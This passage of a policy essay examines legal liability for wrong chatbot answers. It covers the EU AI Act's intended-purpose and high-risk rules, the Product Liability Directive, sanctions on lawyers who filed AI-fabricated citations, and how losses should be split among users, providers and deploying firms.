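None of this would be a problem for a provider that has tested what it advertises. OpenAI has results to support its claim of a 68 percent reduction in answers with factual errors, and the FTC asks whether a company can support a claim, not whether the claim helps users decide when to check an answer. The Texas settlement comes closer to what users need because it requires the company to explain its figures. Under the same requirement, OpenAI would have to tell people what the 68 percent was a reduction from, and on which questions.

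### Intended purpose in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, duties depend on a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use its provider intends, as described in its instructions, promotional material, public statements and technical documents. The terms of use are therefore only part of the evidence. If a provider described its system as entertainment in the terms but advertised it with people sorting out their pensions, it would have to explain the advertisements too.

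Whether a system is *high-risk* under the Act depends mostly on its intended purpose. Uses that usually qualify include marking exams, screening job applicants, deciding whether someone can get credit, and helping a judge research or interpret the law. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, although the Act sets no minimum percentage. The provider must state in the instructions what that level is and how it is measured. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

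These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

Even then, most questions to a general chatbot will fall outside the high-risk rules. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her deposit is not using a high-risk system, because OpenAI doesn't offer it for ruling on deposit disputes. If the body that rules on her dispute used a system meant for interpreting the law, that system probably would be high-risk. A firm that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties. The list of high-risk systems also includes those intended to influence how people vote, which might cover a dedicated voting aid like those that appeared in Gouda and Leiden.

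This division is sensible because a system that marks exams can be tested for that task, whereas nobody can test a system for every possible question. Its weakness is that users still ask general chatbots about their rashes and pensions. A provider can keep that use outside the stricter rules as long as it doesn't present the chatbot as meant for such questions.

The Act also gives people few rights of their own. LG München I found that the Act did not help the publishers, because it provides only for complaints to a regulator and leaves claims between private parties to other laws.

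### Injuries, but not lost deposits

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the product was defective as long as that is likely.

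Warnings count for less under the directive than they did in *Walters*. The directive's preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers can't exclude their liability by contract. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

But the directive covers only some losses. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. Financial loss alone doesn't count, so the tenant can't use the directive to recover her deposit, and a saver can't use it to recover an unnecessary tax charge paid because a chatbot misstated a pension rule. Companies such as the Munich publishers can't use it at all.

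Even when a wrong answer injures someone, it is unclear whether the answer counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice, not the paper. The new directive keeps this distinction, since its preamble says that information is not a product.

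Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The provider will compare the answer to the horseradish column. The patient will reply that no columnist wrote the answer and that software that produces dangerous doses is faulty. The patient's argument seems better, because a chatbot's defects appear mainly in what it writes, and treating AI systems as products would mean little for chatbots if a wrong answer could never make them defective. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the question, so neither side can be sure.

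People with other kinds of loss must rely on national law, which often requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make that easier in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

### Lawyers who did not check

Courts have placed responsibility most firmly on users when the users are lawyers. In the 2023 Avianca case, a court imposed a $5,000 penalty, among the first for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database now contains well over a thousand rulings from around the world on AI fabrications in court filings. The database includes rulings whether or not they imposed a penalty, and many involve people without a lawyer. The total can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings draw on AI or how many fabrications go unnoticed.

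Penalties for lawyers who file fabricated material have grown. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. A federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and wrote that fines and embarrassment were evidently not enough. England's High Court warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk prosecution for contempt.

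Fabricated citations can come close to deceiving a court. In a Californian insurance dispute, a retired judge serving as special master found the cited decisions persuasive, looked them up to learn more, and discovered that some didn't exist. He ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. In the case of the 21 fabricated quotations, the court refused to award the opposing lawyers their costs because they hadn't noticed the fabrications either. Two American federal judges withdrew rulings of their own in 2025 and later explained that members of their staff had used AI to draft them.

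There is little dispute that lawyers should be responsible for checking the cases an AI cites to them. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, and the check is almost always reliable. The client and the court depend on the result and can't easily protect themselves from a mistake. Lawyers had a duty to verify their citations long before chatbots existed, and they charge for doing so. People who represent themselves are in a weaker position, because they may not know where to look up a case or how to read it.

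### Where the cost should fall

The best argument for making the user bear the loss is that only she knows how she will use the answer. The provider can't tell whether a question about deposits comes from a tenant with 200 at stake or from someone settling an argument. If it had to pay for every loss, it might refuse such questions, which would hurt the people it would have answered correctly. The user also decides whether to check the government page.

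Compensation would weaken the tenant's reason to check the answer. In the earlier example, with an error rate of 9 percent and 200 at stake, a check was worth 14.4 to her and cost her 2. If the provider had to refund 90 percent of her loss, the check would be worth only 1.44 to her and she would skip it, even though its total value would still exceed its cost. She will check as long as she bears more than about 14 percent of the loss (2/14.4). If the error rate falls to 3 percent, the check is worth 4.8 in total, and she will check only if she bears more than about 42 percent of the loss.

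A simple remedy is to reduce compensation for people who skip a check they should obviously have made, as courts already do in many accident cases. But whether a check was obviously worth making depends on both the error rate, p, and the loss, L. The user knows L, while the provider is much better placed to know p. If a provider published its error rate on tenancy questions, it could fairly blame a tenant who ignored that rate. A provider that advertises improvement and warns only that mistakes are possible has a much weaker case for leaving her with the whole loss, because it withheld information she needed.

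This reasoning doesn't work for people the answer is about. Someone who reads that a publisher is a fraud can buy a magazine elsewhere. If the claim is false, she loses almost nothing, so she has no reason to check it, but the publisher loses a customer. The publisher can't check either, since it doesn't see the answers other people get, and a contract between the provider and the user can't sensibly settle what the publisher is owed. Only the provider can prevent the harm, at least after it has received a complaint.

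A reasonable objection to liability is that no provider can verify billions of newly written answers in advance. Liability for every false sentence could lead Google to stop producing overviews about any named company, including accurate warnings about real frauds. The Munich approach avoids most of this problem if the duty begins with a complaint. Google would then have to compare the disputed text with its sources and stop repeating it, which is a modest demand. Preventing a system from generating the same claim in different words is harder than deleting a page, but that difficulty comes from the product Google chose to offer. Damages could then depend on whether Google had acted reasonably.

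The firm that deploys a chatbot has the fewest excuses for its wrong answers. Air Canada knew its own fares, could have tested the chatbot on the few hundred questions passengers ask, and would have gained from any ticket sold on a wrong answer. It could also try to recover the cost from the software's supplier. A small firm may have little chance of doing so if its supplier's terms exclude the claim, so it has good reason to read those terms before deploying the chatbot.
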